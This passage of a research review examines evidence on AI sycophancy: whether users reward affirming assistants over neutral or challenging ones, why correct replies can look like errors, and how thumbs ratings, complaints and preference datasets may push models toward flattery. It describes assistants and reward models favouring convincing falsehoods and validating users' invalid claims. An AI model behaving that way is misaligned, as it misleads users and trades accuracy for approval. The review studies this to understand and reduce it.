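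An experiment with 391 people found similar effects of affirmation. Participants rated the affirming assistant well above the neutral one for emotional support (by 0.54 standard deviations) and for esteem, meaning validation and recognition of their strengths (by 0.73). They found the two about equally informative, with a negligible difference of 0.07 for practical advice and new perspectives, so vague or unhelpful answers don't explain the neutral assistant's low share of first choices.

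People may need more than one conversation to get used to an assistant that doesn't take sides. Ibrahim and colleagues therefore ran a three-week study with 1,364 people. A control group had no assistant. The rest each had 12 conversations with an assistant about personal topics, many involving questionable choices such as neglecting sleep or ending a friendship.

Over the three weeks, people with the affirming assistant consistently felt more understood than those with the neutral one. They also found the conversations more helpful, felt better afterwards and were more inclined to act on the advice. Both groups felt more understood as time went on, but the increase was faster with the affirming assistant, so the gap widened. It should have narrowed if users simply needed time to adjust to neutrality.

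The affirming group's preference for asking friends and family rather than the assistant was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale than the neutral group's. The affirming group was also slightly less satisfied with its real social life, at 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. Affirmation thus made the assistant more attractive partly by comparison with other people.

The study provides less evidence about the penalty for challenging users, because it doesn't compare the challenging assistant with the neutral one. It compares the affirming assistant with each of the others, and people preferred it to both. The dropout rate offers some indirect evidence. Overall, 15.7% of people with an assistant failed to complete all 12 conversations, and the share did not differ significantly between the three assistants. Three weeks of being challenged apparently did not drive many people away, though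 they were paid to stay.

### A penalty for challenge, or a default that is agreeable enough

The studies cover different parts of the range from challenge to flattery, so they contradict each other less than it seems from their headlines.

| Study | Task | Assistants compared | Main result for approval | Missing comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Personal conflicts, imagined or real | Affirming, disapproving | Affirming 0.46 to 0.90 points higher on quality, out of 7 | Neutral |
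| Rathje and colleagues | Political topics | Affirming, disagreeable, and default in two of three experiments | People preferred affirming to disagreeable | Neutral on the same topic |
| Naveed and Fain | Policy discussions | Objective, default, two sycophantic | Objective 0.78 below default on respect, out of 5; no significant gain from sycophancy | Neutral with the same tone |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | 30 economic decisions | Baseline, more sycophantic | Extra sycophancy slightly lowered usefulness, enjoyment and demand | Anything less agreeable than the baseline |
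| Ibrahim and colleagues, choice | Personal advice | Affirming, neutral, challenging | 54.6% chose affirming; 25.0% and 20.4% chose the others | Default |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks | Personal advice | Affirming, neutral, challenging, no assistant | Affirming made people feel more understood than neutral | Default |

The pattern has two main possible explanations. One is that users react more strongly to a challenge than to flattery. The other is saturation, in which ratings rise as an assistant becomes more agreeable, then level off, and default assistants are already on the level part. More flattery then adds nothing because users have as much as they want, while making the assistant less agreeable lowers ratings.

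Saturation and a bias against challenges are easy to confuse, as an invented example shows. Suppose users are saturated, so a flattering assistant scores no higher than the default. They give both 4.4 out of 5, a neutral assistant 3.7 and a challenging one 3.0. These users have no bias against challenges, because the challenging assistant scores 0.7 below neutral and the flattering one 0.7 above it. Now suppose instead that users mind being challenged and care about little else, so the neutral assistant scores 4.3 and the other scores stay the same. The challenging assistant is then 1.3 below neutral and the flattering one only 0.1 above. A researcher who didn't test the neutral assistant would get identical results in both cases, with the challenging assistant 1.4 below the default and the flattering one level with it.

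Naveed and Fain are close to that position, since their results fit either reading. They suggest that more sycophancy may have gained nothing partly because the default was already sycophantic.

Conlon and Schwardmann provide the best evidence that approval levels off as flattery increases. They had plenty of data and ratings had room to rise, but they found no preference for more flattery. This levelling off also explains why affirmation did so well for Ibrahim and colleagues and so badly elsewhere. Because language models tend to be sycophantic, Ibrahim and colleagues had to pass each of their neutral assistant's replies through a model a second time to remove any remaining validation. Their affirming assistant was therefore compared with one considerably less agreeable than most people are used to, which left room for affirmation to raise approval.

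The political results fit the saturation explanation less well. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that in the first experiment by Rathje and colleagues, the affirming chatbot made attitudes towards gun control 2.68 percentage points more extreme, but the default GPT-4o had no significant effect. The default evidently wasn't fully sycophantic on that topic. If the same was true of the default in the policy discussions that Naveed and Fain studied, users had room for more agreement but did not reward it, which would be evidence against saturation. However, the two teams used different models and topics, and a chatbot can make people feel validated without making their opinions more extreme.

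Perceptions of bias also suggest a penalty specific to opposition. People who see an affirming chatbot as unbiased seem to treat their own position as neutral, so they see a chatbot that disagrees as slanted but give no extra credit for fairness to one that agrees. But "unbiased" is the best possible rating on that question, so affirmation could not have earned more. The difficulty Cheng and colleagues had with neutral replies is similar evidence. If users take neutrality as approval, neutral and affirming replies should get similar ratings, and disapproval would account for most of the gap. Yet participants in the experiments by Ibrahim and colleagues clearly noticed the difference between neutral and affirming replies, so whether users take neutrality as approval may depend on how the neutral assistant is written.

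On balance, saturation explains more of the results. It accounts for why affirmation beyond the default level brought no gain, and why affirming assistants did much better than a truly neutral one. A simple dislike of challenges predicts that neutral assistants should do about as well as affirming ones. The evidence against a special penalty is weaker, because it comes mainly from one experiment that recorded first choices and used polite assistants and personal dilemmas. People might want affirmation more when discussing their relationships and mind opposition more when discussing politics, in which case each explanation could be right for different topics.

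Both readings predict that a developer who makes a current assistant more challenging will see its ratings fall. They differ on what happens if the assistant stops flattering users but doesn't start arguing with them. If users mainly dislike challenges, its ratings should fall very little. If they are used to affirmation and value it, its ratings could fall substantially, and even an assistant that never contradicts anyone would be rated lower than one that takes the user's side.

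Researchers could test whether the asymmetry is real or a result of saturation by adding a default assistant to the three that Ibrahim and colleagues compared, keeping the tone the same for all four and having people rate each one. If the neutral assistant scored close to the default and the challenging one scored far below, that would be good evidence of a true asymmetry. A neutral score about halfway between those of the default and challenging assistants would favour saturation.

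## Why accuracy earns little credit when users rate

Users notice an assistant's tone as soon as they read a reply, but they often can't tell whether the reply is right. They tend to ask about things they don't know, and if they rate the answer at all, they usually do so before acting on it. Even users with no negativity bias or wounded pride might therefore reward agreement more than accuracy. If this explanation is right, a correct but unwelcome reply should earn much more credit once users learn that it was correct.

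### How a correct reply can look like a mistake

Suppose a question has two possible answers and a user is 80% sure of the wrong one. The user thinks the assistant is equally likely to be reliable, getting 95% of such questions right, or unreliable, getting 60%. The assistant gives the correct answer.

Suppose a user thinks they have a 20% chance of being wrong, and that an assistant is equally likely to be reliable (right 95% of the time) or unreliable (right 60% of the time). A reliable assistant would disagree with the user 23% of the time, either because it is right and the user is wrong (0.2 × 0.95 = 19%) or because the user is right and it is wrong (0.8 × 0.05 = 4%). An unreliable assistant would disagree 44% of the time (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.4). Disagreement is therefore almost twice as likely from an unreliable assistant, so even when the assistant is correcting a real mistake, the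 user should lower the chance that it is reliable from 50% to 34%. If the assistant had endorsed the mistake, the user should have raised that chance to 58%.

The user's confidence in the original answer should also fall, but only to 54%. The assistant still seems slightly more likely to be wrong than right, so a user who tries to rate the correction purely for accuracy will mark it down.

Here, disagreement lowers the user's estimate of the chance that the assistant is reliable by 16 points, while agreement raises it by 8. The user expected the assistant to agree about two thirds of the time, so agreement was less informative, and the difference need not reflect negativity bias. The size of the drop depends on how sure the user is. After a disagreement, a user who is 95% sure should put the chance that the assistant is reliable at only 19%, while one with no opinion should leave it at 50%.

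*Media Bias and Reputation* (Gentzkow and Shapiro, 2006) applies the same reasoning to newspapers. In its model, readers who are unsure of a source's quality think better of it when its reports match their expectations. Firms therefore slant the news towards what their customers already believe, even though this can leave everyone worse off. According to Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle*, firms have a stronger incentive to report the truth when it is more likely to come out later.

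Long experience with an assistant may not teach users how accurate it is, because users who never learn the right answers can only compare its replies with their own reasoning. Gentzkow, Wong and Zhang (2024), in *Ideological Bias and Trust in Information Sources*, modelled people who judge sources this way. In their model, small biases in people's reasoning could produce large differences in which sources they trusted and make them overconfident in that reasoning. A user with a slight bias might therefore come to trust an assistant that shares it over a more accurate one.

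### When a surprising answer is a good sign

The argument can reverse when the answer is a number. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, modelled an assistant that combines its own evidence with what the user already expects:

estimate = expectation + β × (evidence − expectation)

The weight β on the assistant's evidence is close to 1 if that evidence is precise and close to 0 if it is poor. Suppose a user expects a renovation to cost $100,000 and the assistant's evidence points to $150,000. The assistant should estimate $145,000 if β is 0.9, but only $115,000 if β is 0.3. Well-informed assistants therefore surprise people more often.

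If the user's uncertainty about the cost has a standard deviation of $20,000, an estimate of $130,000 is about seven times as likely to come from the well-informed assistant as from the poorly informed one, while an estimate of exactly $100,000 is 1.7 times as likely to come from the poorly informed one. A user who reasoned correctly would then give the assistant credit for surprising them, and a company that wanted to make a weak assistant look strong would have it exaggerate.

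Cheng and Reshidi show that sycophancy can return if users check surprising answers sufficiently more often than expected ones. A check tends to expose a weak assistant, so the company can protect its reputation by keeping some answers close to what users expect. Users in this model examine agreement less closely, but they don't reward it.

The model is theoretical and takes users' checking habits as given, so it can't show how often any of this happens. Selective checking could even help an accurate assistant, because a user who looks up a surprising correction will find that it was right. But the assistant's ratings will reflect this only if the user checks before rating.

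### Ratings before and after the truth comes out

An experiment registered in May 2026 could separate users' liking for agreement from their inability to check answers. Caprini, Goldberg and Jimenez Duran (2026), in *The supply and demand of AI sycophancy*, planned to have 800 American adults answer multiple-choice questions, either on English and mathematics or on political and social facts that people often get wrong. Each participant would see an AI's answers to 30 questions, estimate how likely each answer was to be correct and rate it from 0 to 5 stars. Half would learn the right answer before each rating and half after it. The team does not appear to have published results yet.

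There are four combinations, since the AI's answer can be right or wrong and can agree or disagree with the participant. The two-answer example above shows what to expect from people who care only about reliability. The figures are the probability that such a user should assign to the assistant being reliable if they are 80% sure of their own answer.

| The assistant's answer | Before the user learns the truth | After the user learns the truth |
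|---|---|---|
| Correct, agrees | 58% | 61% |
| Correct, disagrees | 34% | 61% |
| Wrong, agrees | 58% | 11% |
| Wrong, disagrees | 34% | 11% |

These users respond only to agreement before they learn the truth and only to accuracy afterwards. Real participants will probably respond to a mix of both.

Participants' ratings of answers that are correct and agree with them serve as a benchmark, because nobody has a reason to complain about those answers. A correct answer that disagrees with a participant corrects a mistake. If participants still rate it below the benchmark after learning the truth, ignorance can't be the reason, and they may dislike being contradicted.

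An assistant that wrongly agrees with a participant makes the same mistake they did. If the participant rates it highly before learning the truth, the answer may only have seemed right. A high rating afterwards would mean that people value agreement even when they know it misled them. An assistant that wrongly disagrees has either contradicted a participant who was right or given a different wrong answer to one who was already mistaken. Comparing the ratings of the two assistants shows how much credit wrong answers get for agreeing. In a pilot, the smallest difference the team found between these ratings was 0.62 standard deviations, but the registration does not show which was higher.

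In these comparisons, a correct assistant agrees with users who were right and disagrees with users who were wrong, so lower ratings for corrections could come from people's disappointment with themselves. The researchers could avoid this problem by looking only at participants who had answered wrongly, since the assistant randomly agreed with them, corrected them or suggested another wrong answer.

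The design also draws each explanation from ten prepared templates, whatever the answer, so the wording doesn't depend on the content. That makes it a good test of whether disagreement affects ratings more than accuracy does. It can't measure how much users penalize rudeness, because none of the assistants is meant to be rude.

### What people reward when they cannot check

An older experiment tested whether people with no stake in a false belief can recognise a good correction. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, collected 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that the sun looks yellow from space. For each one, five crowd-workers without internet access compared a reply that convincingly confirmed the misconception with one that corrected it and explained why. The workers tended to prefer the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions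 became harder.

The workers may not have held the misconceptions themselves, so hurt pride probably doesn't explain their mistakes. The test also favored the false replies, because Sharma and colleagues had picked each one as the best of 4,096 attempts, according to a model of human preferences, and had not given the corrections the same advantage.

Anthropic used a preference model (another name for a reward model) to train Claude 2, a 2023 assistant. In the same test, that model preferred the convincing falsehood to a bare correction, such as "Actually, that doesn't seem right to me", 95% of the time. It usually preferred a correction with an explanation, but for the hardest misconceptions it still chose the falsehood 45% of the time. The model may therefore have penalized bare corrections partly because they were unhelpful.

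Explanations also matter to people who hold the mistaken belief themselves. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then get advice on five of the questions. In one experiment, some students talked with an assistant and others saw only its recommended answer. The table shows how often students accepted advice that contradicted their answers on the first four questions, when nobody told them who was right.

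| Form of advice | Assistant was right | Assistant was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 25% | 32% |
| Conversation | 81% | 48% |

The answer-only results fit the example of the user who is 80% sure. These students were very confident in their original answers, and most kept them when the assistant only gave a different answer. But in conversation, a correct assistant persuaded most of the people who had been wrong. So a user with a false belief won't always mistake a correction for an error if the assistant can explain it.

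An explanation can also make a wrong answer convincing. Across their four experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that when people were 90% sure of their answer, an AI was about 17 percentage points more likely to change their minds if it argued for the truth. When people were 50% sure, the difference was about one point. People who know little about a subject have the most to gain from an accurate assistant but are the least able to recognise one.

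Agreement can affect people's stated trust even more than it affects their behaviour. An experiment in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (2018) varied how often advisers agreed with participants separately from how often they were right. Without feedback, participants' reported trust in each adviser reflected agreement but not accuracy, while the effect of the advice on their confidence reflected both. One possible reason is that when people give a single overall judgment of an adviser, such as a star rating, they rely on whichever quality comes to mind most easily.

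Users may also fail to credit an assistant for a result they can partly see. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, Bo, Kazemitabaar and colleagues (2025) asked 24 undergraduates to find the faults in two small machine-learning programs. The students used a chatbot that confirmed their misconceptions for one program and a chatbot that corrected them for the other. On average, they achieved 49% of the possible improvement in the program's performance with the correcting chatbot and 5% with the confirming one.

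Yet the students' ratings of the two chatbots for helpfulness, reliability and enjoyment did not differ significantly. They could see performance figures as they worked, and they reported a bigger improvement in their program after using the correcting chatbot. Some blamed themselves for the difference, including one who thought the work had gone worse with the confirming chatbot because of the questions they had asked it. When interviewers asked how the chatbots differed, 17 of the 24 students did not mention anything resembling sycophancy.

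One student behaved much like the user in the example. The student believed that a program was not overfitting (learning its training examples too closely to cope with new ones). The chatbot correctly said that it was, but the student ignored this advice and later gave the chatbot a low reliability rating because of it.

On average, correcting the students did not significantly lower the chatbot's ratings either. The chatbot that corrected students was friendly, and might call an idea great before explaining what was wrong with it. The study was too small to rule out modest differences, but it suggests that users can fail to reward accuracy without punishing disagreement.

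### What happens when errors become visible

Users can judge an assistant harshly once they know it is wrong. In their first experiment, Jones and colleagues gave 123 students an assistant that was right on all, half or none of the first four questions. It agreed with every student twice and disagreed twice, so only its accuracy varied. After each conversation, the students learned the right answer. They rated the assistant that was always right 4.1 out of 7 for reliability, and the one that was always wrong 2.5. They also found the always-wrong assistant less likeable.

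A second experiment used the same procedure, but the students never learned the answers. The ratings were 4.5 and 3.9, which was not a statistically significant difference. On the fifth question, 90% of students accepted contradictory advice from the assistant that had always been right, and 89% accepted it from the one that had always been wrong.

Feedback seems to have lowered the bad assistant's rating more than it raised the good one's. The bad assistant's rating was 1.4 points lower in the experiment with feedback than in the one without, while the good one's was no higher. The comparison is rough because the researchers ran the experiments at different times. They also told the assistants to argue as persuasively as possible even when wrong, which probably made errors harder to spot than usual.

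With feedback, the good and bad assistants differed by 1.6 points, while affirmation added 0.43 to 0.68 points to trust in Cheng, Lee and colleagues' experiments on personal conflicts. This is evidence against the claim that users always give agreeableness more weight than accuracy. But four wrong answers in a row is an extreme failure, and a single error might matter much less.

Visible mistakes can also make flattery backfire. Carro (2024), in *Flattering to Deceive*, asked 100 people three factual questions, such as the month Napoleon died. They gave an initial answer, consulted an assistant and then gave a final one. Half had standard ChatGPT and half a version designed to agree with them. Everyone had to use the assistant for the first question but could ignore it for the others. Of the 50 people with the standard version, 47 used it and followed its advice on all three questions, compared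 with 29 of the 50 with the agreeable version.

Carro told half of each group the correct answer after each question. Among people with the agreeable assistant, trust fell significantly in those who learned the answers (p = 0.0016) but not in those who didn't (p = 0.26). The study did not test whether the two declines differed, so these results don't establish that flattery loses trust only when people can see that it has misled them. People's behaviour suggests a smaller difference, since 13 of the 29 who followed the agreeable assistant throughout had learned the answers and 16 had not.

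Of those 16, 15 told Carro that the assistant's responses were not reliable or accurate, and 12 said this was because it tended to agree with them. So people can distrust an agreeable assistant even when they don't know the right answer. In the example of the user who is 80% sure, the user trusts the assistant more when it agrees because they assume it worked out the answer independently. If it obviously repeats whatever the user says, its agreement is no longer evidence that it is reliable. Carro acknowledges that the flattery was highly exaggerated, which may be why people noticed it even though most of the students in the study by Bo and colleagues did not.

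Research on computer advice before chatbots also found that people react strongly to visible errors. In 2015, Dietvorst and colleagues studied *algorithm aversion*, in which people turn away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even if it would still serve them better than the alternative. But Jones and colleagues cite 2019 work by Logg and colleagues on the opposite tendency, *algorithm appreciation*, in which people trust computers too much. In studies of language models that Carro reviews, McGrath and colleagues found that inaccuracies reduced trust in every AI source they tested, and Dhuliawala and colleagues found that trust recovered very slowly after an AI had been confidently wrong.

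In their last experiment, Jones and colleagues compared AI advisers with human ones and gave participants feedback after every question. On the fifth question, an AI that had been right all four times before persuaded 90% of the people who initially disagreed with it, while one that had been right twice persuaded 55%. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, and the difference was not significant.

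This looks like a harsher standard for machines, but there are other explanations. The AIs were initially more persuasive, so they had more influence to lose. The human advisers often argued badly even when they were right, so they may not have benefited from a good record. The comparison is also less clear because the researchers did not tell participants whether their adviser was a person or an AI. Of those with an AI adviser, 94% recognised it as one, but 53% of those with a human adviser also thought they were talking to an AI.

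The same experiment allows a rough estimate of how much a correct answer raises an AI's persuasiveness and how much a mistake lowers it. In the group where the AI would be right half the time, it persuaded 74% of those who disagreed with it on the first question, before they knew anything about its record. After four correct answers, the rate rose to 90%, or about 4 points per answer. After two correct answers and two errors, it fell to 55%. If each correct answer again added 4 points, each error subtracted about 13, more than three times as much.

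That calculation somewhat exaggerates the imbalance, because an AI that starts at 74% can rise by only 26 points but fall by 74. Still, diagnosticity predicts such an imbalance when people expect an assistant to be right. An accurate assistant may therefore get little credit even from users who check everything it says, although it avoids the much larger losses that mistakes would cause.

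## What votes, thumbs and complaints from real users record

Experiments require every participant to rate the assistant, but ordinary users rate a reply only when they feel like it, and developers get no feedback from the rest. According to the reporting claim, annoyed users speak up more readily than satisfied ones. Conversation logs support this for typed feedback, but there is much less evidence about thumbs ratings, and few complaints seem to be about rudeness.

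### Complaints and thanks in conversation logs

WildChat is a collection of conversations with ChatGPT that people agreed to share in return for free access. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 search 148,715 of the longer conversations for signs of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. It found dissatisfaction in 13,582 conversations and satisfaction in 5,447, a ratio of 2.5 to 1, or 3.4 to 1 when counting individual messages. About 87% of the conversations contained neither.

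Thanks, praise, jokes and sharing personal details counted as satisfaction. A request such as "revise it" counted as dissatisfaction, although someone who asks for a second draft may have been happy with the first. GPT-4 agreed with human labellers less closely on dissatisfaction (a kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) than on satisfaction (0.69).

*WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) used the same collection but a different model and different definitions. Of 10,000 follow-up messages, 17% were negative, 1% were positive and 82% were neither. That is 17 complaints for each expression of thanks or praise, five times the ratio Shi and colleagues found. The size of the imbalance therefore depends heavily on what researchers count as a complaint, but both teams found more complaints than praise.

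Professional programmers behave similarly. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 Google developers who used the company's internal coding assistant for nine weeks. They clicked thumbs-up or thumbs-down on about 200 of some 36,000 turns (0.6%), but about 7% of their typed messages were negative in wording and 1% were positive.

Feedback counts don't prove that annoyed people speak up more readily, because there may be more of them. But Google's developers expressed displeasure seven times as often as pleasure. If they were equally ready to express both, the assistant disappointed them seven times as often as it pleased them, and their average of 17 conversations each is a lot for a tool that disappointing. If it pleased them half the time and disappointed them the other half, they were seven times as ready to express displeasure as pleasure, and if it pleased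 them 80% of the time, they were 28 times as ready.

Even without a negativity bias, users might complain more than they give thanks, because a complaint can get them a better answer and thanks gets them nothing. Nam and colleagues suggest this explanation, and *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025), which found positive feedback in only 1.25% of user messages, adds that satisfied people often leave without commenting. One failed task can also produce several complaints. At Google, conversations with a negative tone lasted about 10 turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones.

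Long conversations contain an unusual share of unhappy messages, presumably because many of the people who got what they wanted have already left. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) labelled every user message after the first in about 100 conversations. In the WildChat conversations, 85 of the 86 messages from the fifth turn onwards contained feedback. Negative feedback was common in later turns and praise was rare.

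Users who leave a conversation aren't always satisfied, though. *UXBench* (Hong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,000 complaints to a large Chinese assistant. More than 83% of the conversations ended straight after the assistant made a poor attempt to fix the problem. A developer who counted every user who left as satisfied would misclassify these people.

### Thumbs ratings are different

A thumbs-down doesn't get the user a better answer, so people have less reason to click it. In 40,000 conversations with the Chinese assistant, Hong and colleagues found 65 clicks on the dislike button (0.16%), 199 typed complaints, and about 15,000 cases in which users repeated or rephrased a request.

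Researchers can't test the reporting claim with that count alone. They would also need to know how many people clicked the like button and how satisfied the silent users were.

Clicks and typed complaints differ enough that they shouldn't be treated as the same kind of feedback. People type complaints largely to get something done, but they click thumbs for other reasons, which might include gratitude. A developer who assumed that clicks were as one-sided as complaints could correct for a bias that wasn't there.

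App-store reviews vary a lot between assistants. *What Users Think of Generative AI* (2026) found that 65.9% of reviews of Microsoft's Copilot and 60.6% of reviews of ChatGPT were positive. Claude had the largest share of negative reviews, at 47.7%, and the lowest average rating, at 3.19 stars out of 5. These ratings may not reflect Claude's manner, because people review the whole app, including its price, limits and faults. Even if annoyed people were always more likely to leave reviews, that alone would not explain why the share of positive reviews differs between apps.

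Developers can correct an imbalance in the number of positive and negative ratings. Hong and colleagues trained a model to predict users' reactions from 8,547 positive examples and 8,559 negative ones. Balancing the sample removes the effect of one group clicking more often, but not differences in why the two groups click. If people mostly click thumbs-up because a reply flattered them and thumbs-down because it failed to do the job, a model trained on a balanced sample will still learn to favor flattery.

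Users also sometimes approve of bad replies. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of 1.5 million conversations with Claude in December 2025, found that sycophantic validation was the most common way the assistant risked distorting people's beliefs. Some users thanked it after it agreed with their conspiracy theories. Others sent partners or relatives messages it had written and soon regretted it. Clear cases of such harm occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000.

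### What the complaints are about

Most user complaints seem to be about something other than disagreement, criticism or manner. A surplus of complaints would push assistants towards flattery only if the complaints were about those things. Hong and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 identify what went wrong in 1,000 replies that drew negative feedback, then grouped the answers and had people check the groups. The table combines some of their categories.

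| Main problem | Share of negative cases |
|---|---|
| Incomplete, misunderstood, wrongly formatted or too little information | 41.3% |
| Too long or repetitive | 34.3% |
| Wrong or unreliable information | 21.1% |
| Tone that did not suit the user's feelings | 2.0% |
| Refusal or safety | 0.9% |
| Technical fault | 0.4% |

Problems with accuracy were about ten times as common as problems with tone. In 1,000 replies with positive feedback, the most common reason for approval was an accurate answer, at 17.4%, while empathetic support accounted for 8.2%. These users therefore seem to give accuracy more credit than the weighting claim suggests. Empathetic support was also a more common reason for approval than unsuitable tone was for disapproval, the opposite of what one might expect if users mainly punished bad manners.

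But the share of dislikes caused by rudeness doesn't show how harshly users treat a rude reply, because assistants are rarely rude. Suppose one reply in 10,000 is rude, and half of those draw a dislike. One in ten is too long, and one in 200 of those draws a dislike. Then 20,000 replies would draw one dislike for rudeness and ten for length. Rudeness would cause only 9% of these dislikes, even though a rude reply was 100 times as likely to draw one as an overlong reply.

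Disagreement is also hard to find in this list. A user who wrongly believed that the assistant had made a mistake might click dislike, and nobody asked users for their reasons. Nam and colleagues acknowledge the same problem with their own data, since a correct answer may frustrate a developer who doesn't understand it. To measure the penalty for disagreement, researchers would have to find replies that correctly contradicted users and compare their dislike rate with that of other correct replies.

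Most complaints in other studies are also about the task. Liu and colleagues sort negative feedback into rephrased requests, remarks that a reply was wrong, corrections and requests for missing information, none of which is a complaint about manner. They also found that refusals made up less than 3% of replies, whether users had responded with praise, criticism or neither. Refusals are unpopular in direct votes, but they are too rare to explain most of the negative feedback in these logs.

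Praise can be a poor guide too. Besides WildChat, Liu and colleagues studied conversations from LMSYS, where people often come to test models. In both collections, the requests that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. In LMSYS they were also of lower quality. Some users praised the model when they got it to break its rules. In WildChat, the requests that led to praise were the best written. A developer who promoted every praised reply could therefore be encouraging good work in WildChat but bad behaviour in LMSYS.

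Liu and colleagues used the content of complaints to improve a model's replies, which helped with short test questions but not with longer, more complex ones. Their automatic labels were also unreliable. They were right only 55% of the time when sorting every message in a conversation into positive, negative or no feedback.

Even rare errors in feedback can matter. Peng and colleagues noticed that users sometimes complained when a model had rightly refused a request. They corrected 572 such cases in a data set of about 186,000, or 0.3%, and trained a reward model on the corrected data. In tests where a refusal was the right response, this model ranked the refusal higher 90.4% of the time, compared with 28.5% for a version trained without the corrections. The uncorrected version was better at ranking helpful answers higher when requests were harmless. Complaints about justified disagreement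 might have a similar effect even if they are just as rare, but nobody in these studies looked for them.

### What makes people prefer one reply to another

Preference comparisons avoid some of these problems, because the rater must choose between two replies whether or not either is annoying. In 2023, Sharma and colleagues used them to estimate which qualities people favour. They had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness, politeness and whether a reply matched the user's beliefs. The pairs came from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a data set in which crowdworkers chose between replies.

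For each feature, a pair scored +1 if the first reply had more of it, −1 if the second did and 0 if neither did. A statistical model weighted and added up these scores, then converted the sum into the probability that people would prefer the first reply. The researchers chose the weights that best fitted the crowdworkers' choices. The model predicted 71.3% of choices it hadn't seen, about as many as a much larger preference model trained on the same data.

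Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred, though not always the best. Truthfulness also helped. But no single feature changed the probability that a reply was preferred by more than about 6 percentage points, so people would choose a reply that matched the user's beliefs over an otherwise equal one that didn't at most about 56% of the time. Politeness was one of the weakest predictors, perhaps because few replies were impolite.

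Suppose, as an invented example, that such a model gives agreement a weight of 0.24 and truthfulness a weight of 0.16. Agreement alone would give a reply a 56% chance of winning, and truthfulness alone would give it 54%. If one reply agrees with the user and the other is more truthful, the agreeable one wins 52% of the time, a slight advantage consistent with the weighting claim.

This analysis can't test the neutral-point claim, because the model gives the same weight to one reply matching the user's beliefs more as to the other matching them less. A crowdworker who loved agreement and one who hated disagreement would make the same choices. The truthfulness scores were also GPT-4's opinions, so a convincing mistake might have counted as truthful.

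Researchers at Meta have found that not all preference data fits the simple explanation that models learn to flatter because people like to be agreed with and choose agreeable replies. The earlier finding supported this explanation for a few years, and it could still be true for some data.

### Agreement with people who are right, and with people who are wrong

An assistant that agrees with a correct user is being accurate, so a preference for agreement may be a preference for accuracy. In the Meta study *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore judged whether each user's claim was valid before asking whether people preferred the reply that agreed with it.

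The team used three sets of human choices. The HH-RLHF crowdworkers had to pick the more helpful reply as if they had written the request themselves. Chatbot Arena records the votes of people who ask their own questions. In Community Alignment, annotators from five countries chose among four replies, in a project meant to capture a variety of values. The team sampled up to 50,000 examples from each set and kept those in which the user made at least one claim.

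A language model then scored each reply's agreeability from 0 to 6. The steps, in order, were strong challenge, soft challenge, clarifying question, neutral, omission, implicit validation and explicit validation. In the bread example, the tactful reply that suggests a higher price would probably score 1 as a soft challenge, and the reply that calls the plan inspired would score 6 as explicit validation. In a separate check of whether replies agreed inappropriately, the grader matched human judgments on about 92% of examples.

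The main measure is the percentage of pairs in which the preferred reply was more agreeable, minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable. The last column, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of pairs, excluding ties, in which the more agreeable reply was preferred.

| Data set | Preferred reply more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points | Wins for the more agreeable reply, without ties |
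|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | 59% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | 59% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | 52% |

People tended to prefer the more agreeable reply, but only slightly. In the first two sets, when the replies differed in agreeability, the less agreeable one won about four times in ten. In Community Alignment, agreeability made almost no difference. Two other graders also found a preference for the more agreeable reply in all three sets, and it was smallest in Community Alignment.

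The measure counts only which reply was more agreeable, so a pair scoring 6 and 5 counts as much as one scoring 6 and 0. Many trivial differences could therefore hide a strong dislike of blunt challenges. The replies in a pair also differ in other ways, especially in Chatbot Arena, where they usually come from different models, so an agreeable reply may have won because it was clearer or more complete.

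The results are more informative when split by whether the user's claim was valid. If people wanted agreement for its own sake, they should have preferred agreeable replies even when the user was wrong. The table shows the gap, in points, for four kinds of claim.

| User's claim | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, about facts | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Valid, about the user's own actions or work | +15.1 | +11.5 | +3.1 |
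| Contested, about morals or relationships | +14.7 | +19.6 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

When the user's factual claim was valid, people in all three groups preferred agreement, which favors honest assistants. When the user made an invalid moral claim, Chatbot Arena voters preferred agreement by 23.4 points and the crowdworkers by 3.4, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable reply.

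Much of the overall preference for agreement comes from cases in which agreement was appropriate, so the average gap exaggerates how much people reward flattery. Raters in different settings also reacted differently to the same kind of mistaken claim, so people giving feedback don't always prefer to be told they are right. Earlier work that Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite also found more social sycophancy in preferred replies than in rejected ones across four data sets, but the differences were small.

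The 23.4-point gap in Chatbot Arena still suggests that agreement mattered more than accuracy to those voters, at least on moral and personal questions, since agreeing with an invalid claim is inaccurate. They were also the only raters who judged answers to their own questions. If flattery works because people want to believe good things about themselves, as Vonk proposes, these voters should be the most receptive to agreement. The crowdworkers only pretended to be the user, which may not be enough to engage their vanity.

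That comparison isn't controlled, because the groups also saw different claims and models and followed different instructions. Community Alignment's annotators may have been thinking explicitly about values.

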